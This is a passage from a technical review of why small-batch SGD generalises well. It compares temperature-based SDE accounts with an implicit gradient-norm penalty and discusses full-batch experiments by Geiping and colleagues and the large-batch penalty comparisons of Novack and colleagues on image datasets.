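In these experiments, the penalty closed a gap between low and high *learning rates*. They did not compare penalised large-batch training with small-batch SGD, so they don't show how much of the gap between small and large batches the penalty would recover. Every run also used small batches and so had gradient noise.

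In *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Vaysse and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse experiment, removing the implicit variance penalty. Their networks label the nodes of a graph, such as products in a large catalogue. They divided the nodes at random into batches and either updated the network after each batch or added up the gradients and made one update per epoch, which eliminates the variance penalty. With plain SGD, accuracy was 77.70% when they updated after each batch and 70.94% when they updated once per epoch.

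The comparison also changes the number of updates, so we cannot attribute the 6.76-point difference to the penalty alone. With Adam, the accuracies were 83.15% and 83.01%, which differ by less than the margin of error. This suggests that slow optimisation caused much of the shortfall under plain SGD, although the theory for plain SGD does not carry over directly to Adam.

Wang and colleagues also do not regard a larger variance penalty as better, because in their account too much variance between batches makes the objective less stable. They recommend random division partly because, in untrained networks, its variance term was orders of magnitude smaller than with other common ways of sampling a graph.

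### Gradient noise as temperature

Much earlier work explained small-batch training through the random fluctuations themselves. By the central limit theorem, the gradient noise of a batch is roughly bell-shaped. For small learning rates, SGD then resembles a *stochastic differential equation* (SDE), which describes continuous descent with random jitter:

$$d\theta = -\nabla L\,dt + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{B}}\;\Sigma^{1/2}\,dW.$$

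Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients and W is Brownian motion, the standard model of a particle moving under random collisions. The ratio η/B sets the size of the noise, so researchers call it the *temperature*. The model is still in use, for example in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026).

*Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) applied this model to several networks and datasets and found that a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size went with wider minima and better generalisation. That result fits both the temperature account and the gradient-norm penalty, because the temperature and the penalty's variance term are both proportional to η/B. To separate the explanations, an experiment has to change the penalty while keeping the temperature the same.

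Smith and colleagues did this with what they call *n-step SGD*, which takes n small steps on the same batch, each with learning rate α, before moving to the next batch. The n steps cover about the same distance as one step with learning rate η = nα. To first order, the noise and the temperature η/B are the same as in ordinary SGD.

However, the penalty has strength α/4 instead of η/4, so it is n times weaker. Taking several small steps on a batch recomputes the gradient as the parameters move, which restores most of the batch's interaction with itself that a single large step leaves out. As n grows at fixed η, the motion on each batch approaches gradient flow and the penalty shrinks to zero.

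They trained a larger 16-4 Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with batches of 32 and tuned α separately for each n. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with ordinary SGD to 88.8% with n = 16. If temperature determined the benefit of SGD, the two methods should have reached similar accuracy after the same number of epochs. Accuracy also fell as n increased when they fixed the total number of updates, and when they tuned both the learning rate and the number of epochs for every n.

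The result also counts against the simplest version of the idea that small batches work better because they allow more steps. In the 400-epoch comparison, 16-step SGD made sixteen times as many updates and still did worse. More frequent updates could still help in general, since repeated steps on the same examples may be less useful than steps on new ones.

Smith and colleagues attribute the drop to runs with larger n becoming unstable at lower values of α, which kept α too low to produce a strong penalty. On Fashion-MNIST, different values of n gave similar accuracy at the same α, even though their effective learning rates nα were quite different. This is the more direct evidence for the penalty, because its strength in the derivation is α/4, whereas the temperature account treats nα as the important quantity.

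The temperature account also faces a theoretical objection. When SGD uses every example once per epoch, the first-order terms add up to −mη∇L in any order, so at that order no noise remains at the end of the epoch. *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement* (Perko, 2025) makes a related point about later epochs. Brownian motion keeps supplying fresh noise, but a second epoch reuses the examples of the first, so Perko replaced Brownian motion with a random process that links the noise in successive epochs. The convergence proofs cover only strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum, so they do not show what happens in neural networks.

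Other evidence favours the SDE. According to *Global Convergence of SGD On Two Layer Neural Nets* (2022), Li and colleagues designed an algorithm called SVAG that converges to an SDE of this kind, and presented experiments in which both the algorithm and the SDE tracked SGD on real networks. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) objects that SVAG does not simulate the SDE directly. SVAG and SGD share an SDE, but their similar behaviour does not show that the SDE describes either of them.

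A similar caution applies to n-step SGD. If two algorithms share an SDE but behave differently, the SDE must describe at least one of them poorly, and that could be 16-step SGD rather than ordinary SGD. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that temperature alone does not determine accuracy than that the SDE fails for ordinary SGD. *Studying Generalization Through Data Averaging* (2022) also found signs that the best temperature depends on batch size, with smaller batches doing best at higher temperatures.

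### Where the approximation is weakest

The modified loss describes the average over many possible runs. A single run can depart from this average, and the derivation does not show how that affects test accuracy. Smith and colleagues expect these departures to matter less than the SDE implies, because with shuffled batches they first appear at order η², the same order as the penalty.

A more serious difficulty is that the derivation assumes mη is small enough to ignore terms of order (mη)³. In the Wide-ResNet experiment, mη was about 24 at the best learning rate, 2⁻⁶, and about 3 even at 2⁻⁹. Smith and colleagues call the assumption extreme and acknowledge that higher-order terms may matter at practical learning rates.

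The accuracy of the expansion depends on both mη and the curvature of the loss, because the neglected terms depend on both. At mη = 24, the expansion can still hold in a direction with very low curvature, but it fails badly in a direction with curvature 1. The error does not necessarily grow at smaller batch sizes, because mη equals Nη/B and stays constant if the learning rate falls in proportion to the batch size. It does grow with the size of the training set.

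Beneventano collected typical settings, in which mη ranges from 0.8 to 78 for a CIFAR network with batches of 64, and from 4.7 to 470 for a network on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. He therefore allows high curvature in his analysis, but still assumes that the parameters move only a short distance during an epoch. His analysis gives the same penalty as Smith and colleagues' when mη times the curvature is small.

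Outside that range, the implicit penalty keeps its full strength in flat directions and becomes much weaker in many steeply curved ones. An explicit penalty has the same strength in every direction, so at practical learning rates it may imitate SGD only in the flat ones. Beneventano's analysis is more general, but his correction depends on the path, and he could not in general express it as descent on a single modified loss.

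Momentum, which most practical training uses, carries part of each update into later steps and also changes the balance. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, averaged over batch orders in the same way and found that momentum adds penalties on both the full gradient and the variance. At the common momentum setting of 0.9, the coefficient of the added full-gradient penalty is 19 times that of the added variance penalty, so momentum mainly strengthens the part of the penalty that full-batch training already has.

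Cattaneo and Shigida found that Adam's memory of past gradients can bias training towards sharper regions. Adam has two memory settings, one for the average gradient and one for its typical size. Based on their theory, they recommend similar values for large batches and a longer memory for the gradient's size when batches are small. A penalty derived for plain SGD therefore may not accurately describe what small batches do under Adam.

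Smith and colleagues lacked the computing power to test very large batches, but they expected that keeping λ proportional to the batch size would stop working there. Their formula gives a reason to expect this. To restore the variance term of a batch of 32 using batches of 2,048, λ must be about 67 times as high, which also multiplies the penalty on the full gradient by 67. With the full batch, no value of λ can restore the variance term, because it is exactly zero. A large-batch run can reproduce the small-batch penalty only by computing it on small groups within the large batch, which Smith and colleagues did not try.

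## Full-batch training that matches SGD on CIFAR-10: Geiping and colleagues

Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image network on CIFAR-10, using all 50,000 training images at every step. They added a gradient-norm penalty computed on small groups of images within that batch, trained for longer, and limited the length of the gradient. With these changes, the network reached 95.68% accuracy on held-out images, against 95.70% for a carefully tuned small-batch SGD run. Full-batch training without the changes reached 75.42%.

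As Geiping and colleagues recount, You and colleagues found in 2020 that tuning could not bring full-batch gradient descent up to SGD's performance, even over long runs. In the abstract of their ICLR 2022 paper, Geiping and colleagues instead conclude that explicit regularisation can "completely" replace SGD's implicit regularisation. Their individual results support a narrower claim about the penalty, because longer training and the limit on the gradient closed about nine-tenths of the gap, and the penalty closed most of the rest.

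### The two training methods

The SGD run used batches of 128 images for 300 epochs, or 117,000 steps. Its learning rate rose to 0.1 over the first five epochs and then fell gradually to zero. Training also used momentum and weight decay, which explicitly penalises large weights. *Data augmentation* randomly flipped and cropped each image at every pass, giving the network more varied examples to learn from.

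The full-batch runs took one step per epoch, and the longer ones lasted 3,000 epochs. These longer runs processed ten times as many images as SGD but made only one thirty-ninth as many parameter updates.

Batch normalisation complicates the comparison because it makes the network's output for one image depend on the other images in the batch. Taking its averages over all 50,000 images would have changed the network as well as the training method. Geiping and colleagues instead took the averages over blocks of 128 images, as Hoffer and colleagues had done. They kept every image in the same block throughout training, because reshuffling the blocks would have reintroduced random sampling.

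Geiping and colleagues trained on all 50,000 training images, so the held-out accuracies must come from CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and they had no separate set for choosing the settings. This probably inflates the full-batch recipe's accuracy a little. It inflates SGD's accuracy too, since researchers have tuned SGD on the same test images for years.

### Where the twenty points came from

The unmodified full-batch run trained for the same 300 epochs as SGD, which gave it only 300 steps. Its final training loss was about 300 times SGD's, so it was still far from fitting the training images. The table shows the accuracy, averaged over five runs, as Geiping and colleagues added changes one at a time.

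| Training | Steps | Accuracy | Final training loss | Share of original gap closed by the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch, unmodified | 300 | 75.42% | 0.521 | – |
| Longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% | 0.0353 | 58.9% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% | 0.0017 | 32.0% |
| Penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% | 0.0016 | 8.3% |
| Blocks of 32 instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% | 0.0016 | 0.7% |
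| Small-batch SGD | 117,000 | 95.70% | 0.0017 | – |

Longer training and clipping together gained 18.43 of the 20.28 points. The penalty, the higher learning rate and the smaller blocks gained another 1.83 points.

The training losses help to explain this division. With clipping, full-batch training fits the training images as well as SGD does, but its accuracy on new images is still 1.85 points lower. Poor optimisation explains much of the original 20-point gap but can't easily explain the last 1.85 points. This remainder is the gap between small-batch and large-batch training that an explicit penalty is supposed to close, and the penalised run closes 99% of it.

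The longer runs needed a new learning-rate schedule. The rate rose to 0.4 over the first 400 steps and then fell to about 0.1. Under the linear scaling rule, the rate would have been 39.

Full-batch training used a higher learning rate than SGD but took fewer steps, and its total training time, which Barrett and Dherin measure as steps multiplied by learning rate, was shorter. The learning rates summed over all steps come to roughly 1,650 for the final full-batch recipe and 5,850 for SGD, and clipping further shortened many of the full-batch steps.

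### Gradient clipping

*Gradient clipping* sets a maximum length for the gradient. If g is the gradient, the clipped version is

$$g_{\text{clip}} = g\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{0.25}{\lVert g\rVert}\right),$$

where 0.25 is the limit that Geiping and colleagues took from earlier work on similar networks. A gradient of length 2.5 shrinks to a tenth of its size and keeps its direction. At a learning rate of 0.4, that step is the same as an unclipped step at a rate of 0.04.

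Full-batch training needed gradient clipping because the loss repeatedly spiked. These spikes occur when the learning rate is too high for the curvature of the loss, a regime in which sharpness hovers near the stability limit. Lower learning rates of 0.005 to 0.05 prevented the spikes, but the network then made too little progress in 3,000 steps. A lower rate also weakens the implicit penalty that Barrett and Dherin derived. Clipping lowers the rate only when the gradient is large. Some spikes remained even with clipping.

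In small-batch training, clipping often limits the influence of a few unusual batches. Here, each gradient covers the whole training set, so the benefit of clipping must come from its effect on the lengths of the steps.

Other techniques from the large-batch literature did not help. Softening the target labels gave 85.94% accuracy, and applying weight decay to only some of the parameters gave 85.99%, both slightly below the 87.36% of the plain long run.

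### Computing the penalty with a second gradient

The penalty has the form that Smith and colleagues derived, with strength η/4 on the average squared gradient of the blocks. Training needs the gradient of this term. For a block with gradient g and Hessian H, it is (η/2)Hg. The Hessian of a network with millions of parameters has trillions of entries, so computing it in full is out of the question, but the product Hg needs only one extra gradient:

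$$Hg \approx \frac{\nabla L_B(\theta+\varepsilon g)-\nabla L_B(\theta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is a *finite-difference* approximation. The program computes a block's gradient g, moves the parameters uphill by a small step εg, and computes the gradient again. The change in the gradient, divided by ε, approximates the product. The program then restores the parameters and moves on to the next block. Geiping and colleagues set ε to 0.01/‖g‖, so the step always had length 0.01.

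The method is exact for any ε on the parabola (k/2)x². The gradient is kx at x and kx(1 + εk) after the uphill move, so the formula gives k²x, which is the curvature times the gradient. In a neural network, the curvature changes during the uphill move. Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* that the finite difference uses the average Hessian over that move.

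They also counted the matrix multiplications needed per layer in a simple network. An ordinary gradient takes about three, the finite-difference version of the penalised gradient takes six, and the exact calculation by automatic differentiation takes nine. Finite differences saved proportionally more time in the full-batch experiments, where one penalised run on eight graphics processors took 3 hours 14 minutes, compared with 8 hours 40 minutes for the exact method.

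The approximation may not be neutral, however. Karakida and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD and found that a fairly long uphill move gave better test accuracy than the exact penalty. If the same held for full-batch training, the gain might belong partly to the approximation and not to the gradient norm itself. (The uphill move is also the core of sharpness-aware minimisation, a widely used training method.)

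The checks that Geiping and colleagues made do not suggest that the finite-difference approximation produced the gain, though most of the figures come from single runs. In a preliminary set-up, the exact method gave 94.34% and finite differences gave 94.20%. A more precise finite-difference formula gave 94.80%, against 94.70% for the ordinary one. The two papers also used different distances. Karakida and colleagues got their best results with moves of about 0.1 times the gradient's length, which is longer than the 0.01 used by Geiping and colleagues whenever the gradient is longer than 0.1.

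### Separating the penalty from the other changes

The fourth row of the table combines the penalty with a doubled learning rate, which peaks at 0.8. Geiping and colleagues also tried each change alone.

| Learning rate peak | Clipping only | With penalty, blocks of 128 | With penalty, blocks of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 93.85% | 94.70% | 94.97% |
| 0.8 | 93.75% | 95.54% | 95.68% |

Doubling the learning rate without the penalty slightly lowered accuracy, so the higher rate alone does not explain the improvement. At the original rate, the penalty closed 46% of the remaining 1.85-point gap with blocks of 128 and 61% with blocks of 32.

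The penalty's strength is η/4, so doubling the learning rate η also doubled the penalty. The extra improvement could therefore come from larger steps, a stronger penalty or both. Geiping and colleagues mention a brief search in which the strength suggested by theory worked best, but they give no accuracies for the other strengths.

The recipe matched SGD's accuracy, but even the strength suggested by theory gives a different penalty from the one theory assigns to SGD. That strength depends on the learning rate of the full-batch run, which peaked at eight times SGD's. In Smith and colleagues' formula, ignoring momentum, the variance part of the penalty is proportional to the strength divided by the group size. At the peaks of the two schedules, that part was therefore about 8 times as strong as SGD's when the full-batch run used blocks of 128, and about 32 times as strong when it used blocks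 of 32.

Removing clipping from the final recipe reduced accuracy from 95.68% to 91.08% in a single run. A much longer run without clipping, of 40,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.08, reached 92.19%, so the penalty alone was not enough to match SGD. Each change's contribution also depends on the order in which one adds them. Without clipping, the penalised run was 3.7 points better than the plain long run, although the two also differed in learning rate and block size. With clipping already in place, the penalty added 1.8 points.

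Long training also mattered. With only 300 steps, clipping gave 84.40% and the whole recipe gave 86.28%, more than nine points short of SGD. Increasing the steps from 3,000 to 6,000 brought no further gain.

Geiping and colleagues then added the penalty to small-batch SGD. Accuracy rose from 95.70% to 95.81%, which is less than the variation between runs. They take this as a sign that the penalty supplies something SGD already has, since a regulariser that helped any training method should have improved SGD too.

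That reading is plausible, but the control may have been weak. If they kept the same formula for its strength, the penalty was at most an eighth as strong in the SGD run as in the full-batch run, because SGD's learning rate was lower. Settings that suit one method can also harm the other. Adding both clipping and the penalty to SGD reduced its accuracy to 93.23% in a single run, and doing the same with blocks of 32 reduced it to 84.35%.

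### Training with no random sampling at all

The 95.68% run was still slightly random because every step used new random flips and crops of the images. Averaging over 50,000 images makes the effect on the gradient small, but the claim that noise is unnecessary should be tested without any. Geiping and colleagues removed this last source of random sampling in two ways.

The simpler way was to use no augmentation. The full-batch recipe, with its settings unchanged, then reached 89.17%. That was 4.85 points above SGD with its default settings (84.32%) but 0.90 points below SGD with double the learning rate (90.07%). "Nearly matches", the phrase in the paper's results section, is more accurate than the conclusion's claim of a match. The comparison also depends heavily on how well the SGD baseline is tuned, since the gain from doubling its learning rate was three times the gain from the penalty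 on augmented images.

For a fairer test, Geiping and colleagues made a fixed set of ten randomly flipped and cropped copies of each training image. The full-batch run computed its gradient over all 500,000 images at every step, while SGD used one of the ten copies of each image in each epoch. The full-batch recipe reached 95.11% accuracy in a single run, and SGD averaged 95.20%, typically varying by 0.09 points between runs.

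This is the strongest evidence in the paper against the need for gradient noise. It is weaker evidence for the penalty, because the paper reports no run with clipping alone. Full-batch training on the same images without clipping or the penalty reached 88.44%, and adding both gained 6.67 points. The test also took far more computation than SGD, since the full-batch run processed 1.5 billion images, 100 times as many, and the penalty roughly doubled the work for each one.

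Computer arithmetic can add slight randomness because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. When Geiping and colleagues computed the same full-batch gradient twice, the relative difference was about four ten-millionths, over 100,000 times smaller than the difference between two random batches of 128. They repeated the augmented-image experiments in a slower mode that makes the arithmetic repeatable, and SGD and the full-batch recipe both scored 95.66%. Repeating the runs with more digits of precision gave 95.66% and 95.62%, respectively.

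Geiping and colleagues note that full-batch gradient descent, although deterministic, may be chaotic, so researchers could still describe its path with statistical models. Their experiments are evidence that random sampling is not necessary, but they do not rule out statistical descriptions of training.

### Other networks

Geiping and colleagues applied the same settings to four more image networks, changing only the clipping limit for VGG-16. The last column gives the share of the gap between clipped full-batch training and SGD that the penalty and the doubled learning rate recovered.

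| Network | SGD | Full batch with clipping | Full batch with clipping and penalty | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.70% | 93.85% | 95.68% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.65% | 92.55% | 96.06% | 113% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.80% | 92.48% | 96.21% | 112% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.80% | 92.59% | 96.08% | 109% |
| VGG-16 | 94.42% | 92.55% | 93.91% | 73% |

The penalty raised accuracy by about 3.5 points or more on the three larger networks, roughly twice the gain on ResNet-18. On those three, the full-batch recipe beat SGD by only 0.3 to 0.4 points, and neither method had settings chosen for these networks. On VGG-16, the recipe was half a point less accurate than SGD, which is within the variation between SGD runs.

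These results make it unlikely that the match on ResNet-18 was specific to that architecture. However, all five networks are convolutional and were trained on the same 50,000 images.

### Small groups without random choice

The recipe removes random sampling but keeps small blocks of images. Geiping and colleagues averaged the penalised gradients over the same blocks of 128 or 32 images that they used for batch normalisation. They formed the blocks in CIFAR-10's stored order and did not reshuffle them during training.

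The variance part of the penalty measures the size of the noise SGD would have if it made a separate update on each block. The full-batch run has no such noise, but the penalty steers it towards parameters where SGD would have less. The method replaces the random choice of examples but still compares small groups of them.

The evidence that the blocks need to be *small* is weaker. Reducing them from 128 images to 32 raised accuracy by 0.27 points at a learning rate of 0.4 and by 0.14 points at 0.8. At a rate of 1.6, accuracy was lower with the smaller blocks (95.23%, from a single run) than with the larger ones (95.69%). The gains at the lower rates probably do not come from batch normalisation, because smaller blocks reduced accuracy in runs without the penalty. The ablations do not include a penalty on the length of the full gradient alone, which would have tested directly whether small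 blocks matter.

Reshuffling the batches mattered little even for SGD. When Geiping and colleagues ran SGD with the same batches in the same order in every epoch, accuracy fell only from 95.70% to 95.25%. They traced the drop to batch normalisation. With a normalisation that does not depend on the batch, fixed batches gave 94.44% and reshuffled batches gave 94.55%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. This agrees with Smith and colleagues' theory, in which the penalty does not need random shuffling.

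In another of their baseline runs, SGD sampled its batches *with* replacement and also reached 95.70%, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. In Beneventano's analysis, sampling with replacement removes the variance penalty from SGD's average path, so accuracy should have dropped if that penalty were the whole source of SGD's advantage. Perhaps the random fluctuations made up for the missing penalty, or perhaps the analysis does not hold at these learning rates. Either way, the explicit penalty's success in full-batch training does not show that an implicit penalty is the reason SGD does well.

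The full-batch training of Geiping and colleagues matches SGD only in accuracy and, roughly, in the shape of the loss around the solution. They plotted the loss along a random direction through the parameters and found a flatter curve, similar to SGD's, when they used clipping and the penalty. Even if full-batch training had reached exactly the same weights as SGD, that would not have identified SGD's implicit penalty, as the early-stopping example of Rudoler and colleagues showed.

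Reshuffling the blocks in every epoch gave all five networks a further small gain of 0.16 to 0.53 points. Randomness may therefore still help a little, though this gain could again come from batch normalisation.

### What one counterexample settles

The run on the fixed tenfold dataset generalised well without gradient noise, so such noise is not necessary for good generalisation. This is true even though the recipe changed several things at once and nobody would choose to train this way. Johannsen's more recent conclusion that noise is necessary for effective optimisation therefore cannot hold in general.

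This experiment does not rule out that noise might be necessary on harder datasets, or for reaching high accuracy with a reasonable amount of compute. With the same number of passes over the data as SGD, the full-batch recipe reached only 86.28% accuracy. Geiping and colleagues describe their method as highly inefficient and recommend SGD for most practical work.

The result is less direct evidence for the penalty, because so much of the improvement came from other changes. Novack and colleagues point out that the study does not focus solely on the explicit regulariser. Later summaries sometimes omit this. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* cites the work as showing that gradient descent with a penalty on large batch gradients performs as well as SGD, but does not mention clipping or longer training. The same paper still calls it unclear whether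 randomness is crucial to SGD's implicit bias or merely convenient for computation.

There seems to be no published full-batch repeat of the whole recipe on another dataset. In *Can Stability be Detrimental?*, the closest follow-up on CIFAR-10, Wang and Roberts (2024) also trained on a fixed tenfold dataset without random sampling, using high learning rates and no penalty. They describe their results as replicating the earlier performance without explicit regularisation, but their best accuracy was 87.32%, with a ResNet-20. That is close to the 88.44% that Geiping and colleagues obtained without clipping or the penalty, and far from the 95.11% they obtained with both. The comparison is rough because ResNet-20 is a much smaller network than ResNet-18, but the result does not show that high learning rates can replace the penalty.

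*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) supports noiseless training in a different way, by comparing mathematical guarantees on the test error of trained networks. For a network trained first on photographs of house numbers and then on handwritten digits, the guaranteed maximum error was 8.7% after full-batch training and 9.0% after SGD. These are upper limits, not measured errors, so they do not establish that the two methods are equally accurate.

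Outside image recognition, Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained language models repeatedly on the same text and found that small batches gave better predictions on new text. Min tried several ways to get the same benefit with large batches, including structured gradient noise, but none gave a clear and consistent gain. A gradient-norm penalty is not among the methods listed. The closest tests of the penalty on other data are by Novack and colleagues, who used four image datasets and large, but not full, batches.

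## Four penalties on four datasets at large batch size: Novack and colleagues

Geiping and colleagues lengthened training, clipped the gradient and added a penalty, all on one dataset. Novack and colleagues left out clipping, compared runs with equal numbers of steps, and tested four penalties on four image datasets. Penalising the gradient norm of small groups of images recovered 72% to 85% of the accuracy that large batches lost. The Fisher trace penalty, which uses labels sampled from the network's own predictions instead of the true labels, recovered 77% of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and all of it on the other three datasets. Two penalties that ignore how the network's outputs affect the loss recovered little or nothing on three of the four datasets.

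### Equal numbers of steps

In their main experiments, Novack and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with batches of 128 and of 5,120 images. For the penalised runs, they split each large batch into 40 micro-batches of 128 and used this split for the penalties. Programs often split a large batch this way when it does not fit in memory, computing each micro-batch's gradient in turn and then averaging the gradients to make a single update.

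The four datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 training images in 200 classes). The main runs used no momentum, weight decay or learning-rate schedule. Each ResNet-18 run lasted 50,000 steps, continuing well after it reached 100% training accuracy. On the CIFAR datasets, that is 128 epochs with small batches and 5,120 epochs with large ones.

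Large batches still did worse, by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. Neither a shortage of steps nor a failure to fit the training images can explain these gaps.

The CIFAR-10 gap is nevertheless surprising. Hoffer and colleagues closed theirs at a batch size of 4,096 by equalising the number of steps, and Smith, Elsen and De found almost no loss of accuracy at 8,192. The large-batch baseline may therefore be weaker than it could be. Novack and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every method, but the values they report for ResNet-18 in the main comparison are all 0.1 or 0.5, which suggests a coarse search. The small-batch baseline is also modest, at 92.33% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.70% for the same type of network in Geiping and colleagues' SGD run, which used momentum, weight decay and a learning-rate schedule.

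### What each penalty measures

For each image, the network puts out one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The parameters affect the loss only through these scores, so by the chain rule the gradient for image i is a product:

$$\nabla\ell_i = J_i v_i.$$

J_i is the *Jacobian*, the table of slopes of each score with respect to each parameter. v_i is the *loss-output gradient*, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each score. For the usual classification loss, v_i is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. If the image shows a dog and the network assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "dog", 0.2 to "cat" and 0.1 to "frog", then v_i is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

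All four penalties have the form

$$\frac{\lambda}{40}\sum_{M}\Big\lVert \frac{1}{128}\sum_{i\in M} J_i w_i\Big\rVert^2,$$

where M runs over the 40 micro-batches. They differ only in the weights w_i that they give to the classes.

| Penalty | Weights on the class scores |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | The loss-output gradient for the true label |
| Fisher trace | The loss-output gradient for a label drawn from the network's predictions |
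| Average Jacobian | The same weight, 1/C, for each of the C classes |
| Unit Jacobian | A random list of total length 1, drawn once per micro-batch |

The gradient-norm version is the penalty that Smith and colleagues derived for small-batch SGD, with a freely chosen strength. The Fisher version comes from *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2020). It is named after the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the curvature of the loss. The sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, its *trace*, equals the average squared gradient length of a single example when the label is sampled from the model's predictions. In the dog example, the Fisher penalty would use "dog" as the label 70% of the time, "cat" 20% and "frog" 10%.

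The two Jacobian penalties, which Novack and colleagues took from Lee and colleagues, leave out the loss-output gradient. If a network generalises better simply because its outputs become less sensitive to its parameters, these penalties should work as well as the other two.

The average Jacobian is a poor test of that idea. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the entries of v_i always add up to zero. The average Jacobian weights every score equally, so it measures how the parameters affect the *mean* score, which has no effect on the loss. The unit Jacobian is a fairer control because its random weights cover every direction during training. But it gives all 128 images in a micro-batch the same weights, whereas in the real gradient the weights depend on each image's label and predictions.

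### Accuracy on the four datasets

The table gives test accuracy averaged over two or three runs, with the share of the gap recovered in brackets.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batches | 92.33% | 71.01% | 39.64% | 93.69% |
| Large batches | 90.00% | 66.45% | 27.71% | 90.37% |
| + Gradient norm | 91.98% (85%) | 70.22% (83%) | 37.78% (84%) | 92.77% (72%) |
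| + Fisher trace | 91.79% (77%) | 71.19% (104%) | 40.25% (105%) | 93.72% (101%) |
| + Average Jacobian | 90.41% (18%) | 65.95% (−11%) | 22.86% (−41%) | 91.76% (42%) |
| + Unit Jacobian | 90.46% (20%) | 66.41% (−1%) | 26.07% (−14%) | 92.08% (52%) |

The gradient-norm penalty closed most of the gap to small-batch SGD on every dataset, but still fell short by more than the reported confidence intervals. The Fisher penalty matched small-batch SGD on CIFAR-100 and SVHN and beat it slightly on Tiny-ImageNet. With so few runs, differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but the gradient-norm penalty's gains of 3.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 10.1 points on Tiny-ImageNet are much larger.

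The pattern was similar without batch normalisation. On CIFAR-10, a VGG11 network scored 78.19% with batches of 100 and 73.90% with batches of 5,000. The gradient-norm penalty raised the large-batch result to 77.62%, closing 87% of the gap. The Fisher penalty raised it to 79.10% (121%) and the average Jacobian penalty to 74.09% (4%). These runs stopped at 99% training accuracy rather than after a fixed number of steps.

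Jastrzębski and colleagues had already tried the Fisher penalty with large batches in a preliminary test. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and increased the batch size tenfold at the same learning rate, which lowered accuracy from 76.94% to 73.7%. Halving the learning rate made training steadier but gave 73.59%. Adding the penalty raised accuracy to 78.7%. This gain was over 150% of the accuracy lost by increasing the batch size, so the penalty probably did more than restore the small batch's contribution. Part of the loss may also have occurred because they didn't search for a better large-batch learning rate.

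### Does the loss-output gradient matter?

Novack and colleagues take the failure of the Jacobian penalties as a sign that the loss-output gradient may be crucial, either to the regularisation itself or to stable training. This gradient weights each image and class differently, so a penalty that includes it can act most strongly where the network is still making errors.

The unit-Jacobian results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet support this. But on SVHN the same penalty recovered about half of the gap, so lowering output sensitivity can help by itself in at least one case. Lee and colleagues also reported benefits from it when they compared runs at the same batch size. Novack and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Lee and colleagues did not study cases with a gap between small and large batches.

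The weights seem to work without much information about the correct answer. The Fisher penalty never uses the true label, and Jastrzębski and colleagues found that a penalty with labels drawn uniformly at random from the classes performed about as well in small-batch training. Even with a random label, though, the loss-output gradient depends on the predicted probabilities, and its entries add up to zero. The unit Jacobian has neither property, and it is unclear which one matters.

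### Why the Fisher penalty recovers more

The gradient-norm penalty follows the theory of small-batch SGD more closely than the Fisher-trace penalty does, yet it recovered less of the gap on three of the four datasets. Jastrzębski and colleagues think SGD implicitly penalises the Fisher trace, and they argue that the gradient norm is only a proxy for it. Both quantities contain the Jacobian, so shrinking it lowers both. Their account therefore does not easily explain why penalising the Jacobian directly did so little in Novack and colleagues' experiments.

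A more specific difference appears as the network becomes confident. The table gives the squared length of the loss-output gradient for one image with three possible classes, the first of which is correct.

| Predicted probabilities | True label | Sampled label (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.140 | 0.460 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.0394 |

At the start of training, the squared gradient length is the same with the true label as it is on average with sampled labels. By the time the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.98, the sampled-label average is about 66 times as large, because the true-label value falls with the square of the probability left for the wrong classes, while the sampled-label average falls only in proportion to it. A Fisher penalty therefore keeps acting on images the network already classifies correctly,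 after the gradient-norm penalty has almost vanished. This may not be the whole explanation, because Jastrzębski and colleagues found that their penalty has to start early in training to work well.

By Smith and colleagues' formula, large-batch SGD at the same learning rate keeps the full-gradient part of the small-batch penalty but loses most of the variance part. Adding an explicit gradient-norm penalty restores some of the variance part but also penalises the full gradient a second time.

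The Fisher penalty adds no such extra term on average. If g_i is the gradient for image i with a sampled label, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[g_i] = -\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla\log p(y) = -\nabla\sum_y p(y) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The labels of different images are independent draws, so in the squared length of a group's average gradient all the products between different images cancel on average. For a group of M images this leaves

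$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i\Big\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2,$$

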